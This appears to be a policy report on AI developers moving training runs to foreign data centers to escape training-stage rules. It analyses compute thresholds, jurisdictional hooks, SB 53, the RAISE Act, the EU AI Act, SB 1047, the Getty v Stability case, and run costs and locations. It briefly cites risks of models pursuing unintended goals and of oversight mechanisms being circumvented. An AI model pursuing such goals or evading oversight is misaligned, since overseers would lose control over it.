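# Moving AI training runs abroad to avoid training-stage rules, and how regulators can respond

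## Training-stage rules and what moving a run abroad means

A training-stage rule is a legal duty that begins when a developer plans, starts or carries out the computation that produces an AI model, even if nobody ever sells or releases the model. Under a deployment-stage rule, the duty begins when the model is sold, released or used. Governments have far more practice with rules on sale and use because they regulate most products that way.

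The difference matters because a developer must eventually offer something in any country where it wants customers, but it can train wherever someone has enough chips and electricity. Developers already rent chips over the internet from cloud companies, an arrangement known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A developer that dislikes a training-stage rule can therefore try renting chips in another country. Whether this works depends on what the rule applies to and which of the people and things involved are still within the regulating country's reach.

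### Training runs and how to measure them

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training is the computation that adjusts them. A training run can be pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Pretraining comes first and gives the model its general knowledge. The developer runs a very large and varied body of data through the model, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's prediction errors. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

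*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, treats the later stages of training as using far less compute than pretraining. By 2025 that distinction was less clear. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes developers who train on data generated by other models and update their models so often that it becomes hard to tell a new model from a modified old one. If a rule covers only pretraining, a developer can comply with it while pretraining at home, then do the reinforcement learning abroad. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models (2025) define a model's life more broadly. It begins at the start of the large pretraining run, and whatever the same provider does to the model afterwards belongs to the same model.

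The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* offers a comparison with driving. A chip's operations per second correspond to the speed of the car, and the compute of a training run corresponds to the distance it covers. The European Commission's formula for that distance is

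C = N × H × U × L

where N is the number of chips, H the peak number of operations per second that each can perform, U the share of that peak the chips reach in practice, and L the time in seconds. One of the Commission's examples is a small model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation this gives

370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

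(the Commission gives 6.5). The same total would take 1,000 chips about fifteen days, or 10,000 chips a day and a half. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". A developer would need about 5.6 million H100-hours at the same utilisation to reach that level.

The formula does not include location, so a thousand chips in Norway yield the same C as a thousand in Virginia. A FLOP threshold alone therefore does not determine which jurisdiction's law applies.

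Developers can estimate compute before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance and so know roughly what N, H and L will be. The Commission accordingly expects providers to estimate the total, within a margin of 30%, before the large pretraining run begins. A legislature can therefore impose a duty based on planned compute. Checking the estimate is harder, because the records of chips, hours and utilisation are held by the developer and the data center's operator, which may be a foreign company located abroad. A second method needs no information about chips. For many language models, compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (fragments of text). Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the results of the two methods to check what a developer declares, although the developer still supplies most of the inputs to both.

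### Why some want duties to apply before release

In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, proposed a training-stage rule that would have required developers to report ongoing or planned training of models above a compute threshold. Developers would have had to report even if they never meant to release the model. President Trump has since revoked the executive order behind the proposal.

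One deployment-stage rule is the EU AI Act's requirement that organisations using high-risk AI systems take "appropriate technical and organizational measures" to follow the instructions for use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that these organisations have no duty to protect the underlying model from theft.

The argument for acting earlier starts from how companies use models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes companies that give their own staff "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request, and that let internal systems run code on company servers or launch further training runs. Customers get neither. Outsiders learn little about this use because a model without outside users produces no user reports, press coverage or independent tests. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*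 (2026), Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced offensive hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the dangers of such use, including theft, sabotage and models that pursue goals nobody intended. Theft is possible long before release because the weights already exist.

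Kwon and Casper also compare AI with other dangerous industries. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing drugs on people.

A legislature that worries about what a company does with a finished model can regulate internal use directly, so that worry is a weaker reason for a training-stage rule than it seems. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both address internal use expressly, though Kwon and Casper complain that key trigger words such as "extensively" are undefined. A duty on internal use is a deployment-stage rule because it begins with use. (*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly counts applying a system to real-world tasks as deployment, even when no customer is involved.) The better argument for a training-stage rule is that such a duty doesn't cover how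 well the developer guards the weights during training, or whether anyone in government knows that an unusually large model is coming.

The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute is a rough guide to danger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* concedes that small models trained on biological or chemical data may pose significant risks even though they take little compute to train, and it recommends using a threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny. That seems right, and it suggests that the first duties in a training-stage rule should be light ones, such as notice and security.

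### What moves when a run moves

People speak of a company "training abroad" as though the company went there. Usually most of it stays put. At least eight things are involved in a run, and each may be in a different country or have ties to one:

- the developer, meaning the company that decides to train the model and directs the work
- its parent company, if it has one
- its staff
- the cloud operator, which runs the data center and rents out its capacity
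- the building
- the chips
- the finished weights, a set of files that the developer can copy across a border
- the users, if there ever are any

Moving a training run abroad means using a different data center and different chips, and sometimes a different operator. The engineers can stay where they are and work by remote access, which means using chips over a network from another location. The company can bring the weights back when the run ends. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the AI company from the compute provider and proposes that the provider act as an intermediary between the company and regulators. It considers the legal entity that owns and operates a data center before the data center's location. It also treats a company that trains in its own data centers as a compute provider, so that the company cannot avoid oversight by calling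 the work internal.

Companies go abroad for many reasons unrelated to regulation. A foreign site may offer electricity that is unavailable at home, or a foreign government may pay part of the cost. Heim and colleagues mention faster service to nearby customers and resilience when one location fails. Host countries, where the data centers are located, often want them. For example, India's data center policy and the European Commission's AI plans both promote domestic facilities on grounds of sovereignty. Heim and colleagues also expect that strict rules in one country would push some customers and providers to countries with laxer rules, and that some states would try to attract them, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate taxes.

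Whatever a company's reason for moving a run abroad, an outsider sees the same lease, delivery of servers and network connection. The company may have good commercial reasons for a foreign site and also be pleased to escape a reporting duty. Proof of which reason was decisive would be in internal messages, if anyone wrote it down. Timing helps a little, since a company that cancels a domestic site the week after a law passes invites suspicion, but this rarely amounts to proof. A rule that forbids moving a run "in order to evade" would therefore be hard to enforce, and a ban on all foreign training would restrict ordinary business. It is safer to base the duty on facts that a regulator can establish, such as who directs the run, how large it is and who operates the machines.

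### Five hooks

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses "jurisdictional hook" to mean a legal basis on which a government claims authority over something otherwise outside its reach. Concretely, a hook is a fact that lets a state apply its law to conduct. Five such facts matter for training runs.

A state may regulate what happens on its territory, so the host country has the clearest claim to regulate a data center. Under the US reading of international law that Richardson and colleagues cite, a state may also regulate conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects on its territory. A government could try to regulate an offshore training run on that basis, but it would have to show substantial effects from a model that may not yet have had any.

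**Person.** A state may regulate its own nationals abroad, companies included. This hook follows the developer, its parent or its staff.

The same principle applies to the cloud provider. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 because US authorities had trouble obtaining data that US cloud companies stored in foreign data centers.

**Hardware.** A state that controls a chip's export may set conditions on where the chip goes and what the buyer does with it.

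A state may set conditions for selling within its borders. Chambers' *Navigating the EU's AI Act* explains that the EU's duties on general-purpose models apply to any provider that places one on the EU market, wherever the provider is established.

*Beyond Training* (2026) adopts a scheme from Hawkins and colleagues that distinguishes three levels of "compute sovereignty": the territory where the machines are located, and the nationalities of the cloud provider and the chip vendor. These levels match place, provider and hardware. The scheme omits person and market because they concern the developer and its customers rather than the compute, but anyone drafting a rule needs them too.

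Several states can claim jurisdiction over the same run, and their demands may conflict. Richardson and colleagues stress that whether a government with such a claim can actually obtain records or stop a workload depends on its enforcement powers, the company's cooperation and agreements with other states.

### Three cases

The rest of this report tests every tool it discusses against three cases. In Case A, a domestic developer trains in a foreign data center run by a domestic cloud company. In Case B, a domestic developer, directly or through a foreign subsidiary, trains in a foreign data center run by a foreign company. In Case C, a foreign developer trains in a third country on chips that the regulating country controls.

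| Hook | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | No | No | No |
| Person | Yes | Yes, though a foreign subsidiary may stand in between | Not through the developer; perhaps through some of its staff |
| Provider | Yes | No | Only if the operator is from the regulating country |
| Hardware | Only if the regulating country controls the chips | Only if the regulating country controls the chips | Yes |
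| Market | Only if the developer sells there | Only if the developer sells there | Only if the developer sells there |

Place in the table means the location of the data center, and leaves aside the argument from effects.

For the United States, Case A covers a large part of the world's capacity. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the country. US companies operated 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value, which the researchers use as a proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share by value was 56%. These figures are rough, because the collection ended in the third quarter of 2024 and projects with no identifiable operator made up 36% of the total value. Even so, a US developer that wanted to move from Case A to Case B would have had foreign operators to choose from. Most other countries' cloud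 companies run little abroad, so Case B is probably the normal case for those countries.

The developer in Case C was never under the regulating country's law, whereas the developers in Cases A and B start out under it and may be trying to leave it. The regulating country is trying to reach the Case C developer through controls on chips. Governments designed many of their tools for cases like C, and a control that keeps chips from a foreign competitor may not affect a domestic company that rents the same chips in the same building. Each of the following sections on a tool therefore ends by stating which of the three cases the tool applies to.

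## Finding what triggers a rule and whether a move abroad escapes it

A statute can mention training in its first definition and still impose no duty until the developer releases a model. Most AI laws with a compute threshold work largely this way. They use training compute to select which companies the law covers, then tie most of the duties to a later event. Training abroad does little to avoid such a law, because nothing in it depended on where the chips were. Anyone judging an offshore move therefore has to begin with the wording, and four questions are usually enough:

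1. Which act triggers the duty? Look for the verb in the sentence that imposes the duty ("train", "deploy", "import") and not only at the verbs in the definitions.
2. Who owes it? It may be the company that directs the run, the operator of the machines or the seller of the model.
3. When does it fall due? Possible dates include the day before the run starts, the day of release, or every three months.
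4. Does any of these answers change if only the data center moves? Leave the developer, its staff and its customers where they are, and put the chips in another country.

Suppose a law requires notice from "anyone who starts a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP in this country". A developer escapes it by renting chips across the border, in both Case A and Case B. Now suppose the law requires notice from "any company incorporated in this country that starts a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, wherever the computation takes place". Renting abroad no longer helps, although starting the run through a foreign subsidiary might. Many real provisions don't mention location. English and American courts generally presume that a statute applies only within its own country unless its wording or purpose shows otherwise, so a drafter who wants to cover foreign runs should state that explicitly.

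### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) shows why a law's definition and duties need to be read separately. The law covers "frontier developers", defined in a passage quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* as those who "trained or initiated the training" of a high-compute model, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The word "initiated" brings a company under the law on the day it starts a large enough run, which looks very much like a training-stage rule.

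Most of the duties come later. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available to third parties, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. They don't have to tell anyone that a particular run is about to start.

SB 53 requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates) to publish a framework, whether or not they have released a model. A company of that size must therefore publish one when it starts its first training run above the compute threshold, before it has a model to release. This is the one situation in which SB 53 works as a training-stage rule. A developer that already qualifies takes on no new duty of this kind when it starts another run.

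Moving the data center abroad doesn't change any of these answers. A San Francisco company that starts a run in Norway has still "initiated the training". If a foreign subsidiary signs the lease, the state could argue that the parent initiated the run by ordering and paying for it. The definition doesn't settle whether California can impose duties on a foreign developer with no business in the state (a possible Case C), which is a constitutional question.

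OpenAI seems to organize its compliance mainly around deployment. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies to models covered by SB 53 and by the EU AI Act, deals with externally deployed models. It extends to internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when oversight mechanisms are circumvented. A company document can't settle what the law means, but this one suggests that these laws have not made the start of a training run the main trigger for compliance.

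New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses training compute to determine which developers it covers. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 required large developers to have a written safety protocol before deploying a frontier model, which makes that duty a deployment-stage rule. The bill applied to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A developer with engineers in Manhattan and chips in Norway has probably developed its model partly in New York, so moving only the chips abroad would have done little to avoid the bill. Later amendments brought the Act closer to SB 53, and neither version requires developers to ask permission to train a model.

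### The EU's notification duty

Article 52 of the EU AI Act comes closer to a training-stage rule. Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks after their model meets the Act's test for high-impact capabilities, or after they learn that it will. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP meets the test. Because the Commission expects providers to estimate compute in advance, they may have to give notice before training begins.

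However, the duty applies to providers that place models on the EU market, and the Act exempts research and development that precedes marketing. Moving a training run from Frankfurt to Virginia therefore does not change the duty for a company that intends to sell the model in Europe. A company that trains in Frankfurt but keeps the model off the EU market probably owes no notice. Although the duty applies at the training stage, it is not a training-stage rule because it depends on placing the model on the EU market.

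A developer could try to exploit this dependence on the market without moving any machines. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes doing this through distillation, which uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student". The developer trains the teacher with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and never offers it in the EU, then trains a nearly as capable student with less than 10²⁵ FLOP and sells only the student. Harned doubts that this would always work, because the Act also allows the Commission to classify a model by its capabilities, using benchmarks and other technical tools. The EU's count is also cumulative and includes the generation of synthetic data, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes, so at least the compute that the teacher uses to produce training material for the student should count. It is less clear whether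 the teacher's pretraining, which accounts for most of the total compute, counts too.

### Duties before training: SB 1047 and safety cases

California came close to enacting a clear training-stage rule in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Before beginning the initial training of a covered model, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. These requirements would have applied even if the developer never released the model.

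The bill defined a covered model by the amount and cost of the computing used to train it. In one version, described in an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, the cost threshold was $100 million, and the developer would calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud compute at the start of training. That method is sensible for offshore runs, because a foreign government's subsidy for a data center would have lowered what the developer paid but not the cost used to determine coverage. The definition also didn't depend on where the model was trained, though a developer might still have disputed California's power over a run in another country.

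After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, whose final report in June 2025 led to SB 53. A later California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and describes it as a very light-touch approach that relies on transparency to ensure safety.

A stricter design would require developers to get approval before training. The approval could rest on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given purpose. *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposes that developers be able to explain why their systems are safe enough "to develop or deploy", and it counts designing, training and fine-tuning as development. A law requiring such a case before development would be a full training-stage rule.

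Evidence about a model's abilities is hard to get before training because there is no model to test. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as compute grows, while its abilities are less predictable. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is gradual. That is only partly reassuring to a regulator asked to approve a run, who needs to know whether the finished model can do the dangerous task. A safety case before training would have to rest mostly on the security of the site, plans for testing during the run, and conditions for stopping. These are reasonable requirements, but they depend heavily on the site, so a regulator could infer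 little about a run in Malaysia from an approval of the same run at a data center in Texas.

An approval requirement also gives a developer more reason to leave than a notice requirement does, because notice requires only some paperwork, while approval can come late or never. The stricter the duty, the more it matters whether its wording still covers a developer that moves its training abroad.

| Provision | When the duty falls due | Training-stage rule? | Effect of moving only the data center |
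|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Within two weeks of meeting the test or knowing that the model will meet it | In timing only; it depends on the EU market | None |
| SB 53 report on a new model | Before release | No | None |
| SB 53 published framework | Once a large developer qualifies | Only for a developer's first covered run | None |
| RAISE Act safety protocol (2025 bill) | Before deployment | No | Probably none if staff stay in New York |
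| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Before initial training | Yes | Model still covered; the state's reach open to dispute |

### Getty Images v Stability AI

The closest litigated example comes from copyright. Making an unlicensed copy in the United Kingdom is an infringement at the moment of copying, unless an exception applies, and training an image model involves a lot of copying. For a developer, UK copyright law therefore works much like a training-stage rule triggered by where the training happens.

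In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), heard in the English High Court, the photography company Getty Images sued Stability AI, a company registered in England, over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. For the UK this was Case B, because Stability used a computing cluster outside the country, owned by the American company Amazon Web Services. The people involved were also in different places. Robin Rombach, who released the first version under an agreement with Stability's founder, was a researcher at a German university and used the cluster over the internet.

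The training data came from LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web addresses and captions compiled by a German non-profit. Stability said training involved downloading the images to Amazon's storage and then making temporary copies in the chips' memory. It accepted that the images included at least some of Getty's. Getty had to prove that some of this copying took place in the UK.

Getty had no direct evidence that Stability had trained its model in the UK. According to Bird & Bird, which represented Stability, Getty inferred this from facts such as Stability's UK registration and its UK-based developers. The inference was enough to survive Stability's attempt in 2023 to end the claim before trial. Getty set out its detailed case on location, which ran to 28 pages, only seven weeks before the trial, and the judge treated it as a very late amendment. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*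 adds that the complexity of the training and Stability's limited record-keeping made it hard to reconstruct what had happened where. At the trial in June 2025, Stability's witnesses testified that all the training had run on cloud servers outside the UK and that nobody had needed to download the datasets to British machines. Getty dropped the claim shortly before closing submissions.

Getty's case against Stability is no precedent for the lawfulness of training abroad. Getty acknowledged that it had no evidence of training in the UK, and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith made no finding on where the training took place, because Stability hadn't asked for one. In a follow-up judgment, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she dismissed the claim but had the order record that Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could later suggest that she had decided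 it. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) therefore goes a little too far when it describes the foreign computing as the single fact that proved fatal to the claim.

The Getty case is better evidence of how hard it is to enforce a rule that depends on location. Getty, an outsider, had to prove where training took place, while the developer held the records. A regulator would have stronger powers to demand documents than Getty had, but it couldn't obtain records that nobody kept. A rule that depends on location should at least require developers to record where each stage of a run takes place.

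Getty also made a claim about imports, which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) calls "a novel attempt to overcome the territoriality of infringement". Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a person infringes by importing an "article" for business purposes while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is an infringing copy. Section 27(3) addresses offshoring by extending "infringing copy" to things made abroad if making them in the UK would have infringed.

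Getty argued that the article was the model weights. It said that making them in the UK would have been an infringement because it required repeated exposure to copied images, even though the weights contained no images. Stability replied that an article must be a physical object, and that something which has never contained a copy can't be an infringing copy.

As Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Copyright and AI* explains, the judge rejected Stability's argument about physical objects and held that an article can include an AI model, even in intangible form. But she agreed with Stability about copies. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, merely using infringing copies to create something doesn't make the result an infringing copy. The expert evidence fits this conclusion. The downloaded dataset took up about 220 terabytes and the first version's weights took up 3.44 gigabytes, roughly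 64,000 times less, so the weights could not have stored all the images. The experts agreed that such models can memorize individual pictures, but there was no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorized any of Getty's.

Getty did win a small part of its trademark claim, because some generated images carried its watermarks. That claim concerned what the model produced for users in the UK, so it didn't matter where the model was trained.

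In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", saying reasonable lawyers may differ on the question. Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported, and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described the appeal as current on November 23. A win for Getty would matter a good deal for models that people download, but it might matter much less for hosted ones, because Getty's theory of importation depends on weights arriving in the UK. Stability also offers its models through online services that run on servers outside the UK, and it has never published the weights for version 1.6.

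### Two ways to stop relying on the server's location

An Indian court gave much less weight to where the servers were. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi for training on its reports, and OpenAI objected that its servers were outside India, citing the Getty litigation. Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Delhi High Court rejected the objection in July 2026. The court saw storage on American servers as the "terminal link" in a chain that also included accessing works in India and generating outputs for Indian users. It feared that ruling otherwise would let infringers evade Indian law by moving that one link abroad.

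This was a ruling on whether the court could hear the case. The court refused ANI an interim order, and the suit is still pending, so OpenAI may still win on the merits. The court's reasoning also relied on ANI's presence in Delhi and on Indian users. If a developer trained abroad on Indian material and never offered the model in India, much of that basis for jurisdiction would be missing.

The EU has tried to settle this point in the AI Act. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of copyright holders to opt out of text and data mining. According to Recital 106, any provider that places a model on the EU market should comply, regardless of where the copying for training took place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain a competitive advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards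 elsewhere.

Critics object that this exceeds what copyright law can do. Copyright is territorial, so American law governs copying in Virginia, and a policy to comply with EU copyright law requires nothing where that law doesn't apply. Also, the words "regardless of the jurisdiction" appear only in the recital, which explains the law but has no binding force of its own. Defenders can answer that Article 53 sets a condition for selling in Europe, without making the copying in Virginia an infringement. The EU may set such conditions for goods and services made anywhere.

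The defense seems right that the EU could require providers to respect opt-outs in all training, wherever it happens, but its reading of the text seems weaker. Article 53 refers to compliance with existing copyright law, so a provider could argue that its American training complied with every law that applied to it. A drafter who means "wherever the training took place" should put those words in the operative article.

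### A run split between two countries

Developers can also leave some stages of training at home. Suppose a company pretrains a model abroad with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, brings the weights home, and continues with reinforcement learning that uses another 4 × 10²⁵. On H100 chips at 50% utilization, the domestic stage would take about 22 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips for nearly seven weeks. The home country has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Whether the model crosses it depends on what the rule counts:

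| What the rule counts | Total | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, wherever it happens | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| All training on home territory | 4 × 10²⁵ | No |
| All training, wherever it happens | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Yes, during the stage at home |

SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, so its threshold would catch this model. The EU's lower threshold would catch it during pretraining, provided the developer meant to sell in Europe. SB 1047 had a special rule for later stages. As *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP became a new covered model. That rule might well have missed this model because, although the domestic stage is large enough, the pretrained model, at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was never a covered model.

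Cumulative counting can still trigger the duty to give notice too late. If the duty applies only once the total passes the threshold, the developer does not have to give notice until well into reinforcement learning, when the weights may already have spent months in a poorly secured foreign data center. Basing the duty on the planned total requires notice before pretraining if the developer has planned both stages from the start. A company that decides on the second stage later has to give notice only when it makes that decision.

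The home country could still forbid anyone to continue training a model on its territory unless the developer documents where the earlier stages ran, how much compute they used, who operated the machines and how the developer protected the weights. The rule could borrow from section 27(3) and treat earlier training abroad as though it had taken place at home. Getty's difficulty wouldn't arise, because the test would be how much compute went into the weights, not whether they contain a copy.

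Such a rule would work in both Case A and Case B, because the domestic stage gives the state territorial jurisdiction even if a foreign subsidiary signed the lease abroad. In Case C there is normally no domestic stage to regulate. A developer in Case A or B can also escape the rule by moving the reinforcement learning abroad. The state would then have to rely on its authority over the company or, in Case A, over the cloud provider.

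## Estimating the cost and feasibility of moving a frontier run

A gap in a rule's wording matters only if a developer can find enough chips abroad, soon enough and cheaply enough to justify moving the run. Outsiders can roughly estimate this from public figures. Suppose a developer wants to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That much compute is five times SB 53's threshold and fifty times the EU's.

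### From FLOP to chips, power and rent

Rearranging the European Commission's formula gives the number of chips:

N = C / (H × U × L)

Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds. On H100s at 40% utilization, the run needs

5 × 10²⁶ / (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 163,000 chips

or 351 million chip-hours. At 30% utilization the number rises to 217,000. It could also fall by half, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers assumed here, and some developers can do much of their training in 8-bit.

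Most developers would rather use newer chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, measures data centers in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same total computing power. In data that Globaia (2026) republished, Epoch AI counts 18,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips as 46,488 H100-equivalents, so each B300 has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. The same data imply about 2.2 kilowatts of IT power (the power for the servers) per B300 and 1.5 per H100. According to Epoch AI, cooling and other overheads add 20–50%.

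| | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 163,000 | 64,000 |
| Chip-hours | 351 million | 139 million |
| IT power | 240 MW | 143 MW |
| Power including overheads | 290–360 MW | 170–215 MW |

Rental prices vary a lot. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives $5.97 per H100-hour for Amazon's Capacity Blocks, a prepaid product that costs the same in every region Amazon lists. At that price the run would cost $2.1 billion. It would cost less on newer chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median posted price of $5.45 per chip-hour for the newest group in November 2026, or about $760 million for the run. That figure is probably too low for B300s, because the group also includes the RTX 5090, a gaming card. IntuitionLabs found on-demand prices of $6.88 to $14.24 at the three largest cloud companies, or $1 billion to $2 billion for the run.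 The calculations below use $1 billion, or $7.20 per chip-hour. An owner would pay less, around $400 million based on an estimate IntuitionLabs cites for racks of Nvidia's GB300.

Electricity prices hardly affect the choice of country. With 30% overhead, the B300 version of the run uses about 400 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* gives a power price of 4 to 5 cents a unit at a Norwegian site, against up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe. If the unit is a kilowatt-hour, the run's electricity would cost about $18 million in Norway and up to $40 million elsewhere, a difference of up to about 2% of the rent. A developer might still choose Norway for power, but only if it couldn't get 200 MW anywhere else.

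It is also hard to tell from posted prices whether anyone has 64,000 chips to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a market in early 2026 with high prices and almost no chips available. A developer that can't find existing capacity has to wait for new buildings. CoreWeave's Norwegian site took about 18 months from the start of construction to operation, and the first two buildings of the Malaysian campus described below took about 19 months from land clearing.

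### Where the chips are

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Pilz and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the country had about 75% of the performance in their dataset and China had 15%, while older supercomputing powers such as the UK, Germany and Japan had very small shares. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These figures leave between 10% and 18% for all other countries combined.

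The sites in Globaia's copy of the Epoch data had about 13.9 million H100-equivalents in early September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that it covered 44% of the world's AI compute that month, which implies a world total of roughly 32 million. If 18% of that is outside the United States and China, other countries have between 5 and 6 million. The example run would need about 3% of these for three months. There are enough chips abroad in total, but they are spread over many sites and most already have users.

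The table lists some of the larger foreign sites. The last column shows how long the run would take if the developer had the whole site to itself.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Status | Likely user | Days for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 584,000 | Operating, by estimate | Unknown | 25 |
| CoreWeave Norway | 51,000 | Operating | Possibly OpenAI | 288 |
| Southgate Melbourne, Australia | 46,000 | Operating, by estimate | Unknown | 315 |
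| Microsoft Narvik, Norway | 265,000 | Projected for late 2026 | Microsoft | 55 |
| Stargate UAE, first stage | 253,000 | Projected for December 2026 | OpenAI | 58 |
| One EU AI gigafactory | 100,000 | Planned | Undecided | 146 |

Only the Malaysian campus is both operating and has enough chips to finish the run within 90 days, and half of its capacity is inferred. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* counts four buildings as operational from October 2026 because they looked mostly complete in the spring and Epoch allowed six months to finish them and bring them to full capacity. The firmer estimate is 282,000 H100-equivalents in January, which would still be enough to complete the run in 52 days. Epoch doesn't know who owns the chips, so outsiders can't tell whether a newcomer could rent any. Other large sites may exist, since Epoch covers less than half the world's AI compute.

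The sites in Norway and the Gulf already seem to have customers. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* lists OpenAI as a possible user but labels this speculative. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed no working capacity in November 2026. It projected 200 MW for December and 1,000 MW for January 2028, but its latest satellite image was a year old, and a similar data center in nearby Ajman had been delayed by more than a year.

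Announcements elsewhere are much larger than anything in operation. Latitude Media's *AI infrastructure investment is going global* mentions a 1.2-gigawatt project in Portugal, which has secured its power, and a 1.5-gigawatt project at NEOM in Saudi Arabia. DayOne has secured about 450 MW of grid capacity for a campus in Batam, Indonesia, according to Converge Digest's *Singapore's DayOne Accelerates Growth with US$4.5 Billion Raise*. For India, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI plans to build 1GW+ data center in India* (2025) relays a Bloomberg report and calculates that the site could hold at least 59,000 chips. The article's inputs (72 chips for every 120 kilowatts) give 600,000, so the published figure seems to have a misplaced decimal point. The site was still only a plan, and OpenAI was looking for partners.

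Estimates of available computing capacity should heavily discount announced megawatts. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers" whose backers apply for power without firm plans to build. Malaysia has a national moratorium on data centers, and TechNode Global reports a developer's claim that its Johor campus is one of the few projects with both site approval and power. Europe's public AI computing program is mostly too small for a frontier run. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) describes 19 AI Factories with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, meant for researchers and smaller companies, and five planned clusters four times that size.

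It is much easier to find a site abroad for a run just over SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a run needs about 33,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, and either CoreWeave's Norwegian site or the Melbourne one could finish it in about two months. A regulator should therefore do this calculation for both the smallest run the rule covers and the largest run anyone is planning.

Who operates the foreign site determines which of the three cases applies. For an American developer, CoreWeave Norway would be Case A because CoreWeave is an American company, and Nusajaya would be Case B because its operator, DayOne, is based in Singapore. In Richardson and colleagues' dataset of foreign projects, local companies operated 19% of AI projects by value, and companies from third countries (other than the United States and China) operated almost none. The researchers could not identify an operator for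 another 25%. An American developer seeking a foreign operator would therefore mostly have to choose a local company, with a few exceptions such as DayOne.

### What else a move costs

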